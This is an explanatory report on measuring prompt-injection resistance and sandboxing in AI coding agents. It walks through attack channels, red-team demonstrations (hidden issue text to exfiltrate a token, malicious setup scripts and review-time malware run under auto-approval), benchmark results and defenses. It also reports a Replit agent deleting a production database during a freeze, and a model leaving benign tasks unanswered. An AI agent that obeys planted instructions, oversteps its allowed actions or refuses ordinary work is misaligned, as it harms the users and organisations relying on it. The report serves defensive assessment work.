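# Verifying sandboxing and prompt-injection resistance in AI coding agents

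## Coding agents, prompt injection and security assessment

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a repository (a software project's source code and history), edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. Because the agent reads text by many authors and acts with somebody's access rights, security assessors have started to look for two properties, prompt-injection resistance and sandboxing. Prompt-injection resistance is how reliably an agent avoids a harmful outcome when an attacker controls some of what it reads, where the agent's configuration, the outcome and the attacker are all specified. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network, processes and credentials that a program can reach, whatever the program tries to do.

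Earlier coding tools had less need of sandboxing or prompt-injection resistance. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) sorts the tools into three generations. From 2020, completion tools such as the first GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines in an editor. From 2022, chat assistants wrote code in conversation. With both, a person usually had to put the code in place and run it. Since about 2024, agents have had direct access to files, the web and the shell (the program that runs typed commands), so a model's output can take effect before anyone reads it.

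Estimates of how many developers use agents vary considerably. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used agents at work weekly and 68% daily from May to July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), which surveyed 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April, reports that 59% used agents at work at all and 37% daily. Stack Overflow's sample includes executives and students, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since only 40% of its full-stack developers reported daily use. JetBrains' higher figures warrant some caution because it sells coding agents, although it reweighted its sample for familiarity with its own products. Even Stack Overflow's 59% is nearly double the 31% in its 2025 survey.

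It is less clear how closely people watch these agents. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block it from making system changes without approval. These figures don't contradict OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers switch on auto-accept, which lets the agent run commands without a confirmation prompt.

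### A bug fix, from request to build

Suppose a company keeps its product's code in a public repository, and a user reports in the issue tracker that the export button produces an empty file. A developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix the bug.

The developer wrote the request herself, and the agent starts with her permissions. It sends the request and some of the surrounding code to the model provider, the model returns an action such as opening a file, and a program on the laptop carries out the action. The program sends the result back to the model, which returns the next action. Unless someone has restricted it, the program can reach whatever the developer can, including other projects, saved keys, cloud accounts and the network.

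The agent then reads the repository. Employees wrote most of it, but outsiders wrote some of the changes that maintainers accepted, and strangers wrote the packages the project depends on. A few of the files are rules files, which contain plain-text guidance that the agent loads in every session. OWASP advises reviewing changes to them as strictly as changes to the build system, because anyone who alters one can influence every later session.

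The issue comes next, and anyone with a free account may have written it. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by capability. The least capable can only place text in issues, code comments, documentation and web pages, but this step requires no access to private systems.

To find matching error reports, the agent calls a tool server, a program that offers data and functions to agents. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside systems. An MCP server can supply resources (read-only data), prompts (reusable instruction templates) and tools (functions the agent can execute). The server's operator writes each tool's description, which the model reads along with the tool's replies. A reply may contain text from somebody else, such as what a website visitor typed just before the error. Tool calls often run with the privileges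 of an access token stored with the server, which may give access to far more repositories than the one with the bug.

Approving a tool server once is not enough, because its operator can change it later. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a malicious MCP package whose publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that sent data out.

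The agent edits the export function and runs the tests. The laptop then executes code from the repository and its packages under the developer's account, so an attacker who has hidden harmful code there does not need to influence the model. The test output also returns to the model as text, which lets an attacker try to influence it through a crafted error message.

Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the project. Such pull requests are now common. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) draws on a curated dataset of 33,596 of them, opened by five coding agents. The company's build system runs its checks on the proposal, and a second agent may review it. The build system may hold organisation-wide secrets, including the credentials for releasing software. It also automatically runs some files that the first agent could have changed, such as build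 scripts. This makes the build system a downstream component, a program outside the sandbox that later reads, loads or runs something the agent wrote.

The agent pipeline is the agent and everything that feeds it, runs it or uses its output, including the editor, extensions, tool servers, build system, credentials and network. The developer asked for one small fix, but the work used her own privileges, the tool server's and the build system's, as well as text from people she has never met.

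### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker who wants to misuse those privileges can plant instructions in material the agent will read, such as a file, an issue or a tool's reply. This is indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues with establishing that retrieved text can redirect an application built on a language model even when the attacker has no direct access to the model.

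Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments they process. According to Help Net Security's account of OWASP's 2026 report on agent security, no reliable method exists for marking some tokens as commands and the rest as data. A sentence in a bug report can therefore work as an instruction, and developers have no defense as dependable as the ones that keep a customer's name from running as a database query.

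In the bug-fix task, the issue might contain a passage that the web page hides from human readers but that the agent receives in full. If the model follows it, the tool carries out the attacker's instructions with the rights the developer gave it, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider gets it to misuse its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. Attackers usually aim, according to Fortune (2025), to make a coding tool leak data or execute malicious code, and during 2025 researchers found critical vulnerabilities to this kind of attack in tools from Amazon, Cursor, GitHub and Google.

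### Why resistance and sandboxing belong together

A crude formula helps to separate the work of the two properties. The expected loss from planted text is roughly

$$p_{\text{read}} \times p_{\text{act}} \times L,$$

where $p_{\text{read}}$ is the chance that the agent reads the text, $p_{\text{act}}$ the chance that it then acts on it, and $L$ the average damage if it does. Resistance lowers $p_{\text{act}}$. A sandbox lowers $L$, because an agent that has turned against its user still cannot read a key or contact a server that lies outside the boundary.

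Resistance alone is a weak basis for trust, because it is probabilistic and attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Independence is an unrealistic assumption. A model that resists a text once may well resist it again, which lowers the attacker's chance, but attackers also learn from failures, which raises it.

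A sandbox alone can't stop the bug-fix agent from sabotaging code, because the agent must be able to edit code and propose changes to do its job. Limits on file and network access won't block a subtly sabotaged export function, because writing one takes the same access as a legitimate edit. The remaining defenses are the model's resistance to prompt injection and the human reviewer.

Both properties matter when an agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker may then need only one planted instruction to get data out. The developer's agent has all three by default. It has to read other people's text and at least the company's code to do its job, so external communication is often the easiest of the three to restrict. Egress control does this by limiting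 which outside network addresses a program can contact.

### What the incident records can support

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers kept 199 that they could verify and in which an action chosen by the agent led to the harm or served the attacker. Coding agents were involved in 67 of these (34%), more than any other kind of deployment. Prompt injection on coding agents was the largest group when incidents were sorted by deployment and root cause, with 27.

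The 34% does not measure how unsafe coding agents are, partly because they are also among the most common agents. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, 28 are coding agents, according to Help Net Security. Public records also depend on who publishes. Kumar and colleagues, whose registry holds 487 records, decline to estimate failure rates because a single research website supplies their largest block of entries and people seldom report a control that held.

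The records also mix harm with demonstrations. Of 285 entries in the registry that came from vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, only 5 involved a real consequence for a real party. Wang and colleagues found that prompt injection accounted for 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, but only 2 of 72 incidents that did harm in the wild, across all kinds of agents. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker. Language models assigned these labels, though one author checked a random sample of 30 incidents and agreed with every label.

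In a typical case without an attacker, a Replit coding agent deleted the live production database of the company SaaStr in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent had production credentials and a task that seemed to call for a database change. Prompt-injection resistance would not have helped, but a boundary that kept those credentials out of the agent's reach would have.

The public record of harm so far supports sandboxing more than resistance to prompt injection. But that record may understate the harm from injection, because victims may not notice or disclose a quiet theft of data, while a deleted database is hard to miss. The demonstrations show that injection attacks work on products people use.

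### Ways of assessing security

An organisation that wants to show it has dealt with these risks can turn to several kinds of assessment, and they answer different questions.

A maturity model grades an organisation's practices in ordered levels. The pattern goes back to the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1991 after the US Department of Defense asked for a way to judge software contractors. Its five levels run from "initial", where success depends on individual effort, through "repeatable", "defined" and "managed" to "optimizing", where organisations measure their own processes and keep improving them. Others later applied the scheme to security, as OWASP did in its Software Assurance Maturity Model.

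A verification standard is a list of testable requirements that a system meets or fails. In a certification, an outside body vouches for the result within a stated scope. A product benchmark scores a model or product on a fixed set of tasks. The best-known coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and HumanEval, measure whether the code is correct but not how the agent behaves under attack, as *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

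| Instrument | What the assessor judges | Result | Example from the bug-fix task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity model | An organisation's practices | A level | Do all teams follow one rule for approving tool servers? |
| Verification standard | A particular system | Pass or fail on each requirement | Can the test run on this laptop contact an unapproved address? |
| Certification | Whatever lies within the certificate's scope | A dated certificate from an outside body | Did an auditor confirm the controls, and were developers' laptops in scope? |
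| Product benchmark | A model or product in the benchmark's own set-up | A score | How many sample bugs does the agent fix? |

A result that answers one security question can be mistaken for an answer to another. A company can have a good approval process and still have a misconfigured laptop. A system can pass every test in March, then change with an update by April. This is a practical concern for coding agents, since Help Net Security counts seven projects in OWASP's survey that release new versions daily or faster. A good benchmark score for the underlying model also doesn't show which files and credentials the developer's copy of the agent can reach.

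Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind many claims about agents. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes the AI Risk Quadrant, an assessment of 100 commercial and public agents. The assessment ranked coding agents second among ten classes in capability and eighth in defence. It found no independent verification for 83% of the defences it credited, and isolation of the agent's execution was among the hardest to verify. Unverified defences may still work, but an assessor cannot tell which ones do.

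Suppose the developer's company tells a customer, in answer to a questionnaire, that its agents are sandboxed and resist injection. This might mean that a vendor's manual describes a sandbox, that somebody ticked a setting on one laptop, or that a tester attacked the whole pipeline last week and failed to extract any data. What evidence must an assessor see before accepting the claim?

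## What it means for a coding agent to resist prompt injection

When the company tells its customer that its agents resist injection, it could mean several things. An attack involves four events: the agent reads the planted text, follows it, and takes a harmful action, and the action has an effect, such as a stolen key. A defense can stop the attack at any of these events and a test can measure any of them, so two honest reports on the same agent may reach opposite conclusions.

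### From reading to effect

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, describe an attack on a Google coding project that shows how far apart the events can be. A stranger filed what looked like an ordinary bug report, with a passage that GitHub's web page doesn't display. The passage contained instructions for the project's agent, which looks for duplicate reports, to copy an access token to a place where a later build step might publish it.

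The agent reads the passage if it receives the report's raw text. It follows the passage if the model treats the copying as part of its task. The harmful action happens only if the surrounding software then runs the command. The attacker benefits only if a later step publishes the token while it is still valid.

| Event | What "resistant" means | How a defense can work | What a good result leaves open |
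|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the text | The text never reaches the model | Remove outsiders' text beforehand | Would the model follow text that slips through? |
| It follows the text | The model treats the text as material, not as an order | Train the model, or mark outside text | Would other wording work? |
| It takes a harmful action | The software refuses the model's request | Require approval, or check each tool call against rules | Can a permitted action do the same harm? |
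| The action has an effect | The attacker gets nothing from it | Withhold credentials and network access | Can harm travel through what the agent must be allowed to do? |

Published tests often stop partway down this chain. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), which proposes a model-level defense, counts an attack as successful once the model responds to the injected instruction. This is a reasonable test of a model, but it doesn't show whether any file would have been deleted. Nakibly and Babo went further by replaying 43 attacks found on GitHub. They gave five models mock tools and recorded the actions each model requested, but executed none of them. Four models never followed an injected instruction, while the smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied at least partly with 8 of the 43. Since nothing ran, the replay can't show how many of the 8 would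 have had an effect.

A model can also avoid an attack by failing to complete its task. In the same replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and to 6 even after the researchers removed the hidden text. These refusals block the attacker's instruction but leave the bug reports unsorted, which may suit an attacker who only wants to disrupt the project. Resistance rates therefore need to be reported together with task completion rates.

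### What a claim has to name

The definition of resistance has three blanks to fill: the agent's configuration $C$, what the attacker controls and knows, $A$, and the harmful outcome $O$. In symbols,

$$R(C, A, O) = 1 - P(O \mid C, A),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the outcome over a stated number of attempts. "Our agents resist injection" leaves all three blank, so no test result could refute it.

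In the replay, resistance depended heavily on the configuration. GPT-5.6 Luna complied with 8 attacks and GPT-5.6 Terra with none, although both models come from the same company and generation and received identical items and instructions. If a project moves its issue-sorting agent to a smaller model to save money, $C$ changes and the old result no longer applies.

Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by access, placing those who can only plant text below those who publish tools or extensions and those who can also tamper with network traffic. An assessor who tests an agent with planted issues learns little about its resistance to a malicious tool server. The attacker's knowledge of the target also matters. Of the 43 attacks on GitHub, 9 named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently read the project's workflow first.

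Whether an agent resists can depend just as much on what the attack is trying to achieve. Luna complied with 4 of the 8 attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a note that an issue had passed review, and with 4 of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. It complied with none of the 16 that tried to give the agent an unrelated task. Testing only for stolen secrets would have missed half of Luna's failures.

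An assessor could check, and possibly disprove, a much narrower claim, such as that an outsider who controlled the text of an issue failed in 500 attempts to get a repository secret sent to an outside address. The claim would also specify the agent version, the model and that automatic approval was switched on.

### Model, software and deployment

Some resistance comes from training models to prioritize the operator's standing instructions, then the user's request, then retrieved text. This protection applies wherever the model is used, but the model won't always follow that order, and a model update can alter the protection without any change to the company's settings.

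The software around the model removes or flags suspicious text, marks for the model which passages come from outside, and sets rules for which commands need a person's consent. Claude Code's "auto mode" and Codex's "auto-review" leave much of the decision about consent to a classifier, which lets commands run without asking the person if it classifies them as safe. The classifier may also be a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with the same text that misleads the agent.

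At the deployment level, the company can make the harmful action impossible. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that labels issues doesn't need a token that can change code. If the agent doesn't have one, an attacker who manipulates both the model and the approval classifier still can't use the agent to change code.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction between "in-band" defenses, which work inside the model or on the text it receives, and "out-of-band" defenses, which decide outside the model whether to allow an action. It reports that attackers who adapt to a defense have broken most of the in-band defenses they tried, while out-of-band defenses have had little such testing. For an assessor, it also matters who can supply the evidence. A vendor can vouch for the model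 and most of the software, but only the company that uses the agent knows which token it gave the agent.

### Setup steps that fetch the attack

These distinctions are easy to apply to a hidden instruction to steal a token, but harder to apply to a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a freshly cloned project running. The project's notes described a normal setup. When the agent tried to use the software, it got an error message with an instruction to run an initialisation step first, and it did so. That step fetched a value from an external record the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave the attacker a live connection to the machine with all the developer's permissions.

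Hall and Engelbrecht say that the repository contained no malicious code. It did not contain the final payload, but one of its scripts ran whatever the outside record returned, and a careful reviewer could have objected to that.

This attack meets the definition of prompt injection because the attacker planted instructions in material that the agent read. But nothing diverted the agent from its user's request. The developer wanted the project running, the documentation explained how, and a person who followed the same documentation would also have lost control of the machine. One could reasonably call this ordinary malicious software with an agent as the victim. A test that counts an attack as successful only when the agent abandons its task would record this run as a pass. A definition based on the outcome would count the configuration as having failed, because an outsider gained control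 of the machine.

A detector that searches text for suspicious instructions would be nearly useless here, because many harmless projects print the same kind of error message. It would do better to examine the action and flag any script that executes whatever an outside server returns, however routine the documentation makes it sound. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it fetches. That would help, but the attacker can change the outside record at any time, perhaps after the user sees the commands but before they run. Running an unfamiliar project where it can't reach the developer's credentials protects them even if nobody spots the trick.

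### A security review that runs the malware

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration in which its researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to security-test a copy of an open-source library, a task that called for treating the code with suspicion. The researchers had added a script that appeared to run standard checks but launched a disguised program, along with harmless source code that seemed to match the program. The library's front-page documentation only recommended running the script before proposing changes. In their automatic approval modes, the agents ran it without asking.

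The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 noted that the added files weren't part of the original library, and in some Opus 4.8 noted that the program didn't match its supposed source, but both still ran the program. The institute reports numerous successes but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

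This is a clearer case of injection than 0DIN's. Someone who asks an agent to review untrusted code has given it no reason to trust the tools that come with the code, but the planted documentation led the agents to trust them. The documentation contained no overt command to do harm. According to the institute, when the maintainer of another library overtly told coding agents to delete code, Claude Code caught the instruction, but other agents didn't. A test made up of overt commands would overstate how well agents resist documentation that contains none.

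The models' observations suggest that a detector should stop the run when a program does not match its source. These models mentioned the mismatch but continued. A simpler rule, which requires no detection, is that nothing from the code under review may run on the reviewer's machine outside an isolated environment.

The AI Now Institute draws the much broader conclusion that developers can't repair the flaw within the model, and that human approval won't make up for it because people tire of prompts and defer to automation. It therefore advises against letting any agent take in untrusted data while it can execute arbitrary code, which would rule out most coding agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the vendor Polygraf AI agrees about the model but blames the set-up, which combines untrusted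 data, command execution and sensitive access in one process with only a safety classifier as a guard. The demonstration fits his narrower reading better, because it covered two products in that set-up and didn't include an attempt to break out of a sandbox, which the institute argues attackers could do.

### Hidden text with a legitimate purpose

The reverse problem is text that looks like an attack but isn't one, which Nakibly and Babo found in a survey of GitHub. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for passages that the website hides from readers but that agents receive. They confirmed that 2,281 were addressed to AI, of which only 43 were attacks. In 1,519, projects were steering their own agents, for example with a note that one agent uses to claim a task so that others leave it alone. Another 374 were instructions about what an agent writes, such as the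 language of a review, and 345 were restrictions on agents or requests that they identify themselves.

You can't tell an attack from a legitimate instruction by its wording. A project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while a stranger who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking it. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack as text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. By this definition, most hidden instructions aren't injection, even though they reach the model in the same way.

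Detectors that judge by wording do badly on such material. The researchers' language-model classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of them and found 11 other attacks that the classifier had mislabelled. Removing all hidden comments stopped every attack in the replay, but would also break projects that depend on them. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that an agent receives hidden text from a project's own members and bots but not from outsiders.

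This is good advice for a maintainer whose agent reads strangers' issues, but it has two limits. The first is that who counts as an outsider depends on whose agent is reading. A repository's owner is an outsider to a visiting contributor's agent, and 13 of the 43 attacks came from the owner's account, mostly to exploit such agents.

Authorship is also hard to establish. GitHub copies a project's templates into each contributor's post, and 60% of the passages that remained after automatic classification were template text that the poster hadn't written. A filter based on the poster's name would have mistaken the project's own instructions for an outsider's and removed them. A filter for hidden text would not have caught the 0DIN or AI Now cases, because the text was in plain view.

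### The case against full resistance

Better training and better detectors will presumably reduce these failures. Whether they could ever eliminate them is a separate question, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that they couldn't. Their preprint's argument rests on four premises:

1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations.
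2. The model has no label of origin that an attacker can't imitate. Delimiters are only more text.
3. The same computation that takes in the untrusted text also decides on actions, such as whether to call a tool.
4. An attacker can encode one request in unlimited ways, and training covers finitely many.

The first two premises make it hard to recover where a piece of text came from. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal representation and must guess whether its source was trusted, when both answers are equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is

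$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs 1% of the time. The third premise lets untrusted text influence the choice of action, and the fourth means that no amount of training can certify that every encoding will leave that choice unchanged. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind can't guarantee perfect prevention.

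The overlap is plain for single words at the model's input, because "delete" has the same representation whoever typed it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap but don't prove it. Their assumption has some support, since meaningless strings of characters are known to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The argument rules out a guarantee, but it gives no estimate of risk. An error rate above zero may still be tiny, and a lack of certification doesn't prove that a particular model will fail.

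The property that Pant and colleagues study also covers less than the word "injection" suggests. It requires only that a model's decisions stay the same when the same content arrives in a different encoding, so decisions may still depend on what the text means. The documentation in the AI Now demonstration influenced the agent through its meaning, so a model could satisfy this condition perfectly and still run the script. This seems to me the more serious obstacle for coding agents, or at least the one that mathematics about encodings won't remove, because users want agents to follow a project's documentation, and honest and dishonest documentation can read the same.

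*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi et al., 2026) gives a related result for filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, and small changes to its input produce only small changes in its output, then it can't make every output strictly safe. Roughly, a path of gradual changes from a safe prompt to an unsafe one must cross the border between them, and such a filter must leave some prompts on that border unchanged. The result doesn't rule out defenses based on better training, new architectures or filters that sacrifice some usefulness.

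In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

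### Separating control from data

Pant and colleagues' result doesn't apply if something outside the model decides which actions are allowed, since that removes the third premise. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or a file name, but can't give the planning model instructions. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these tags against written policies before every tool call.

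A planted instruction can therefore change a value but can't add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data may select among branches already in the plan but can't create new ones. The attacker can still corrupt the data. If the plan is to send a file to the address in a document, whoever wrote the document chooses the address, and only the policies can stop the file from being sent there.

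On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly office-style tasks for agents with tools, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. However, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original results, and it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

The loss would probably be larger in coding, because a coding agent's next step often depends on what it has just read. A planner given only "fix the export bug" can't determine which file to change or which command to run after a failed test. It can write a plan with many branches or leave the choices to the quarantined model, but the second option lets untrusted text influence the work again. In the 0DIN case, CaMeL could have blocked the initialisation step because it wasn't in the user's request, but that might also have prevented the agent from getting a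 legitimate project running.

Other designs give up less. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several, including FIDES, which attaches security labels to data as it moves through the agent; Progent, which checks tool calls against programmable privilege rules; and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments. Progent can be added to an existing agent through a proxy, whereas CaMeL requires a rewrite. But such rules depend on their writers foreseeing how an attacker could misuse an allowed action. For example, a rule that lets the agent run the project's tests also lets it run any code an attacker has put in them.

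David C reports a simpler principle from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. After reading a stranger's issue, the bug-fix agent could then do only what the stranger could. On a public project, it could propose a change but not merge it or read the company's keys. This works for many bug fixes, but it becomes awkward when the task needs private code or a paid service, because almost everything a coding agent reads has some outside author, and somebody must then decide when to restore the agent's privileges.

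No such design handles the case in which the untrusted text is the agent's task. Nakibly and Babo found an example in the repository of a small game bot, whose owner had a coding agent implement users' feature requests. One user asked for a new command and added that it should secretly award him a million points. A system that tracks the origin of data could refuse any code derived from a user's request, but it would then refuse every feature request. Somebody has to read the code to notice that it awards the points.

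## How resistance to prompt injection is tested

No known design can rule out prompt injection in coding work, so to measure an agent's resistance, an assessor has to attack it repeatedly and count how often the attacks succeed. Published success rates against coding agents range from zero to well over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the attacks were set up rather than differences between the agents.

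### Building a test

A tester of the bug-fix agent first chooses a channel, the place where the planted text will sit. It could be the issue, a rules file, a tool server's reply or a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions for a task. Skills deserve a test of their own because almost anyone can publish one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan in which the security company Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from public registries.

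The way malicious text reaches an agent can by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. *CARI* describes an experiment that delivered the same malicious text to the same agent in three ways. With GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time from a static file, 35.6% from a log, and 93.3% when the text came back as diagnostic feedback on something the agent had just run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%, so a tester who tried only the static file would have concluded that Sonnet was nearly immune.

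She then gives the agent an ordinary task that will bring it to the planted text. The wording of the request seems to matter little. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried five requests on the code editor Cursor with the same 20 attacks, and 15 to 19 attacks succeeded with each request. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. Two variants that kept most of the original framing succeeded 17 and 19 times out of 20, while two that dropped more of it succeeded 0 and 1 times. A tester who tries only one unpersuasive attack can therefore mistake a vulnerable agent for a safe one.

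The planted goal should represent a real harm without causing one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, tricked agents into using fake software packages that only printed a message, and served them from a private copy of the public package registry. How malicious the goal should look is less obvious, because a model may refuse to steal a key when it recognises theft, yet follow an injected instruction to do something that looks harmless. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, therefore used arbitrary, mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, arguing that attackers can chain harmless steps into a harmful sequence. This better isolates whether a model follows instructions from outside text, but gives a worse estimate of how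 often an attack would steal a key.

Next, the tester needs a way to tell whether an injection succeeded. The most dependable way is to check for a concrete effect, such as a dummy key reaching a server the tester controls. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) inspect the state of the repository after each run where they can, because a successful injection can't corrupt that check. Some harms leave no such trace, as when planted text persuades a reviewing agent not to comment on a flaw. For these cases, the researchers use a language model as judge and then check every reported verdict themselves.

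Because a model's output varies, testers repeat each attack, using a fresh copy of the project each time so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. They also run the task without the planted text to check whether that text caused the failure. In one of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks, a contributor proposes a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a rules file that tells the reviewer to leave such matters to another team. Claude, acting as the reviewer, missed the flaw but caught it when the rules file was removed, so the file caused the failure. Finally, testers run ordinary tasks with the defenses switched on to check that the agent can still complete them, since an agent that does nothing would also resist every attack.

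### Tests on coding agents

The best-known large test is AIShellJack, a framework from Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper. It contains 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers put each attack in a rules file, loaded the file into one of five real projects, and asked the editor's agent to improve the code according to the rules. They set the editor to approve commands automatically, ran each test once, and counted an attack as successful when the commands the agent ran roughly matched the one the attacker wanted.

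When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Success rates depended on the editor as well as the model. On one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 76.8% of the attacks in Cursor but 41.1% in GitHub Copilot, and Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. These products and models date from mid-2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools developers have installed now.

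Even as a historical figure, 84% is easy to misread because many of the 314 commands only gathered information, such as listing the system's settings. Across the five projects, these exploratory attacks succeeded 91.1% of the time, while the nine that sent data out succeeded 55.6% of the time. The researchers checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand and found that their automatic check was right in 99.1% of cases, but about a tenth of the attacks counted as successful had not run to completion.

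GitInject tests agents that work inside a project's build system, with no person present. Most earlier benchmarks simulate the tools, so the agent asks to run a command and the test program returns an invented reply. GitInject creates a temporary repository on GitHub, runs the real workflow and then deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues used it to run eleven attack scenarios, five times each, on workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Each provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack.

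Resistance again depended on the channel. Six of nine models resisted every attack in the text of an issue or pull request, excluding one that only ran up the bill, which the researchers counted separately. Both attacks in a rules file succeeded against seven of the nine, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The workflow had fetched the outsider's rules file with the rest of the proposed change, and the agent's software loaded it as the project's own guidance. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks through both channels, which shows that a model can sometimes compensate for the software around it. But the platform can also undo a model's resistance. An attack in a pull request that sought a secret token failed all five times on GitHub and all five times on GitLab, but succeeded all five times on Hugging Face.

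Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulated benchmarks with live runs on 69 attack paths to see what simulation misses. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the live runs, AgentDojo missed 10. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14, mainly because the real build machine held a stored credential that the simulated one lacked. InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% versus 73.9%), because 55 of the 69 paths failed and a benchmark that predicts no attack will work is right about all 55. An assessor who sees only accuracy figures would therefore choose a benchmark that detected none of the working attacks. None of the three was built for this setting, as the researchers point out, and a simulator with a more realistic machine would do better.

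They also measured each countermeasure against both attacks and ordinary work.

| Countermeasure | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave GitHub's credential in the working copy | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including rules files | 4 | 3 |
| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
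| Review only known authors' contributions | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures | 3 | 0 |

The zeros were inevitable because all nine attacks came from outsiders and the filter blocks outsiders. It would not stop a malicious rules file that the project had already accepted. Five ordinary reviews are also too few to measure a loss of usefulness precisely.

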